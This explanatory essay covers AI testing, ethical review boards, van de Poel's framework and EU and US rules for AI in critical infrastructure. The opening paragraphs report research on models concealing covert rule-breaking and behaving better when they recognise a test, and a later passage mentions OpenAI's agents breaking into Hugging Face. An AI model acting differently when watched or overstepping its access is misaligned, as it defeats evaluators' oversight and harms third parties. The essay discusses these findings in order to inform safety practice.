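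Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models to stop covert rule-breaking, such as secretly withholding information. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model treated the situation as a test and more common if it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

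Anthropic reported related evidence for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same year. In about 13% of conversations with an automated tester, the model's output included a remark that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model's behaviour got worse in some cases. These measurements all concern models from 2025. Newer models may well recognise tests more often, and they may do so without mentioning it in their output.

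Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise, including in real use. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind will make them more confident in this figure without correcting it.

Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real work, and can check the result by suppressing the model's suspicions, as Anthropic did. Neither method can guarantee that the model has been fooled. Researchers in West Virginia found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by fitting them with measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor a model after release and compare its rate of harmful actions with the rate in tests. A company can do this only if it records what the model does in use, including in customers'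 homes and businesses, and customers may not want it to.

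## Ethical review and legal duties before deployment

Testing can estimate how often a system will fail, but someone still has to decide whether other people should live with those failures. In an ethical review, people who did not build the system ask who bears the risk, whether those people agreed to it, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose a program lowers home heating to relieve the power grid, and tests show that it leaves one home in 10,000 too cold on a winter night. An engineer may find that rate acceptable, but a reviewer would ask whether the cold home is likely to belong to an 85-year-old who cannot use the program's app.

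### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Because releasing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society, even if the company does not call it one, Van de Poel turned to the ethics of experiments on people.

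Medicine's main safeguard, informed consent, is hard to apply to interconnected AI. A patient in a drug trial mostly risks her own health, while a power failure affects everyone on the grid. If everyone affected had to agree, any one person could block deployment. Even if each of 200,000 households independently had only a one in 10,000 chance of refusing, the chance that none refused would be about two in a billion. A company also cannot inform people of risks it does not know about. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replied that a unanimous vote would be too strict, while a majority vote is arguably no longer consent.

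He instead derived 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be fair. The table applies them to an invented service, in which an electricity company wants an AI agent to use weather forecasts, prices and residents' calendars to adjust the heating in 200,000 homes.

| Condition | What the heating company could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning first | Run simulations and a trial in its own offices |
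| 2. Monitor the effects and protect privacy | Record room temperatures but not who is at home |
| 3. Be able and willing to change or stop | Let the duty engineer return every thermostat to manual control |
| 4. Contain the risks | Fit thermostats that never let a room fall below 16 °C |
| 5. Scale up deliberately | Start with 500 homes in the first winter |
| 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Choose thermostats that work with other firms' software |
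| 7. Do not undermine resilience | Keep the reserve power stations |
| 8. Have good reason to expect a benefit | Estimate the savings on bills |
| 9. Assign responsibilities clearly | Agree who acts if the weather data are wrong |
| 10. Inform the people involved | Explain what the agent controls |
| 11. Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Apply to the energy regulator |
| 12. Give participants influence | Let a residents' panel change the temperature limits |
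| 13. Let participants withdraw | Switch off the agent within a day of a request |
| 14. Protect vulnerable people | Leave out homes with babies or seriously ill residents |
| 15. Share risks and benefits fairly | Pass savings to tenants as well as landlords |
| 16. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Pay for burst pipes |

A neighbour who never joined the scheme is harder to protect. If the agent turns 5 kW of heating back on in every home at once, demand rises by 1,000 MW and she may lose power too. She cannot withdraw without leaving the grid, so her protection depends largely on the regulator (condition 11) and the reserve power stations (condition 7).

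Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation unless a stronger moral reason outweighs it. This allows for honest judgement, but it also lets a company claim that any expensive condition is outweighed. Learning from the experiment may also be difficult. The *Editors' Overview* of a collection on the subject reports Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning in systems made of people and technology. The heating company cannot hold the weather service, the grid and other firms' programs constant, so it may never discover which of them made a home cold. People also use technology in ways its engineers did not expect, as *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* notes in applying van de Poel's framework to AI at work. A cold tenant may hold an ice pack against the thermostat to get more heat, and the company's temperature records will then be wrong.

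### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early on, before they know its effects. By the time they know them, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Connections make a system even harder to change at the later stage, because other organisations come to depend on it. When the heating service has 500 customers, the company can redesign it in a week. Five years later, the grid operator may have closed a power station because it counts on the service, and landlords may have removed the manual controls, so both would have reason to resist a change. The French supermarkets had reached this stage with refrigeration controllers that were too old to receive security updates.

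Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology in small steps and learn from each one, rather than rely on better predictions of its effects. He thinks prediction has limits and can draw attention to dramatic but improbable dangers, such as "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. Eric Drexler, who proposed the scenario, later accepted that it was not very likely.

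Deploying in small steps also requires some prediction. A surge of 1,000 MW would not show up in the first 500 homes, but anyone can predict it by multiplying 5 kW by 200,000.

### What research ethics boards leave out

Universities already have boards that review research before it starts. The American ones, called Institutional Review Boards, grew out of a 1979 report written after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. These boards protect the people being studied. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, quote the federal rule that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research. One argument for this limit is that it keeps a board from blocking a study because its members dislike what the findings might lead to.

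If a university tried the heating agent in 50 homes, its ethics board would check the residents' consent and privacy. The board would not consider a later release to 200,000 homes or count neighbours on the same grid as research subjects. If the company sold the agent as a product, usually no such board would review it. Many boards also decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects.

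AI conferences have also added ethical reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, organisers of the ICLR conference screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. Researchers have finished their work by the time a conference reviews it, so reviewers can ask for a paragraph about risks but can hardly ask for a different design.

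### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University set up a review in 2020 that comes earlier and considers harm to society. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must submit a statement describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues, who run the review, added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

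The funding programme first chooses proposals on merit. At least two panel members, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and may ask for changes, sometimes several times. The programme releases no money until this process is complete, but it keeps the final decision.

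In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones for a response, and eventually supported all 41. Some changes affected the design. A team building AI tutors, for example, committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present. Other changes were weaker. A team developing a sensor for stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore that explanation.

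Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. Even if the review influenced none of the 12 projects whose leaders did not reply, the share would be nearly 40%. But the survey had no comparison group, and some researchers had applied for the grant because it included the review. The survey also measured opinions, so it cannot show whether any project did less harm.

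By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million of funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024). The panel most often raised bias (in 80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). It raised errors and malfunctions in 34%. None of the listed categories is about failures that spread from one system to another.

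The panel did find a harm that crossed domains, though, when it considered where people would use a tool. One team planned an AI system to diagnose certain cancers, and the discussion turned to insurers who might use its results to refuse claims. Accuracy tests would not have revealed this problem, and a more accurate tool might even be more useful to such an insurer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The duties include documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting (summarised in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*,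 Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026). People must also be able to oversee the system and, where relevant, it must have built-in limits that it cannot override.

The Act regulates each AI system separately but requires the maker to consider some connections. The maker must document how the system interacts with outside hardware and software and, where relevant, monitor its interactions with other AI systems after sale. A maker of home battery agents would therefore have to consider rival agents, though it may have no access to their designs. The Act would not have covered the router in Arkansas or CrowdStrike's faulty file, because neither was an AI system.

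In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance do not qualify. This spares many harmless products the paperwork, but it is poorly suited to connected failures, which often begin in parts that nobody regarded as safety equipment, such as a calendar. A heating agent sold to save money might also have no safety function under this definition, although it can leave someone without heat.

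The fundamental rights impact assessment is the part of the Act closest to an ethical review. Before first using a high-risk system, certain organisations must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm may follow and what they will do if it happens. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. But the law firm Freshfields notes that it excludes AI linked to critical infrastructure. A water company that uses AI to monitor pressure therefore need not carry out the assessment.

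The Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, and WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) confirms that this includes critical infrastructure. The provider needs an approved plan, but in most cases the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A trial can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants can leave at any time, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, which reproduces the rule on consent, participants must freely consent beforehand, after learning the test's aims and possible inconvenience.

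These rules meet several of van de Poel's conditions, but only participants have to consent, so the neighbour on the same grid again has no say. The 2026 amendment also added *Article 60a*, which provides for similar trials of AI in products under separate EU safety laws, such as vehicles and aircraft. In vehicle trials, the bystanders include all other road users.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for infrastructure were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendment came into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. McCann FitzGerald's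 *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* noted that the Commission was still consulting until 23 June 2026 on which infrastructure systems counted as high-risk.

The delay has a reasonable basis, because companies cannot easily follow unfinished standards. It also illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption carries over to the new date, operators have 16 more months to install systems that may escape the duties for years. Connecting such a system to something new might not count as a change in its design.

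### American guidance and voluntary pauses

The United States has no comparable federal law and relies mainly on guidance. A framework published by the Department of Homeland Security in November 2024 divides responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Covering this chain of organisations suits failures that spread from one to another, but compliance is voluntary.

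In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for AI in industrial control systems, which run pumps, valves and power stations. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI at all, to test it before relying on it, and to keep people in charge with a safe way to switch it off. The principles address links between systems only from the viewpoint of a single operator, who can inspect the connections into its own plant but not those between its suppliers.

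Sharma and Pursiainen argue that official documents of this kind set broad limits but rarely explain how to apply them. They propose matching human control to the task. With safeguards in place, software may balance electrical loads alone, because people cannot react within milliseconds. When an operator restores a failed service, a person should approve each major step. In a crisis, people should set the goals and limits. This approach is sensible for a single system, but human approval can become the weak point when many systems need it at once, as it did for Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

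AI companies have also made their own promises. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped using the research model behind most of the attack. It now expects staff to pause work after a serious alert that they cannot quickly rule out. Both steps satisfy van de Poel's condition that experimenters be willing to stop. But OpenAI had let the test continue after staff found the agents' message board. The new rule covers OpenAI's own work and still leaves the decision to the company. Hugging Face, which bore much of the risk, had no say in either decision.

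### The case against review

Delaying a system that saves lives can lead to deaths. Suppose a system would prevent ten deaths a month but has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. During a three-month review, 30 people would die whom the system would have saved. Each percentage point off the chance of disaster saves ten lives on average, so the review is worthwhile only if it brings the chance below 2%. If the chance had been 1% at the start, a review of that length could save at most ten lives on average and would not be worthwhile. This is a good argument for short reviews of systems that can do little damage, and for letting a few people benefit early while the review of a wider release continues.

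The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a more fundamental objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people become safer largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so requiring proof that something is harmless before anyone may try it prevents discoveries that would have made them safer. Van de Poel also cites his point that efforts to prevent expected risks often reduce the ability to cope with unexpected ones. For instance, a power company that spends its whole safety budget on risk assessments has no money left in it for spare transformers.

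Trial and error works when people can survive the errors, notice them and correct them. Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time on three occasions between 2024 and 2026. The grid survived and people noticed each time, but no binding rule required the data centres to correct the problem. Wildavsky's argument for trial and error therefore partly supports duties to report and correct failures, even if it counts against long reviews before deployment. Van de Poel accepted part of the argument when he included resilience among his conditions.

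Critics also doubt that boards know enough. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its kind of review takes time and expertise, and suggests recruiting extra reviewers for unusual projects. The panel Bernstein and colleagues described had members from nine departments, including anthropology and medicine but not electrical engineering, so it would have needed help to review the heating agent. Leaving ethical review to the builders is no better. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* cites evidence that researchers are generally poor at spotting ethical issues in their own work.

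A review can also become a formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, warn that some researchers treat ethics approval as a box to tick. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to focus on public benefit, so applicants may gain little by being frank about harm. Stanford's review supported all 41 proposals, which could mean that its coaching worked or that its standard was low.

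Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing projects retrospectively as well as approving them in advance. This would be especially useful for connected systems, because many of their connections do not exist when the project is approved. A reviewer who returned to the heating service after two winters could ask what now depends on it and compare the company's promises with its records.

The hardest objection to answer is that no reviewer sees the whole network. Companies keep their suppliers and settings confidential, and a board at one company has no power to question another. A 2022 EU directive on critical infrastructure partly addresses this problem. It covers 11 sectors, which Sharma and Pursiainen list, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. Whether or not they use AI, operators that a government designates as critical must assess how much they depend on other sectors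 and how much other sectors depend on them. If a national authority compared these assessments, it could discover that a hospital and a water company would both stop working without the same supplier, as long as each knew it used that supplier.
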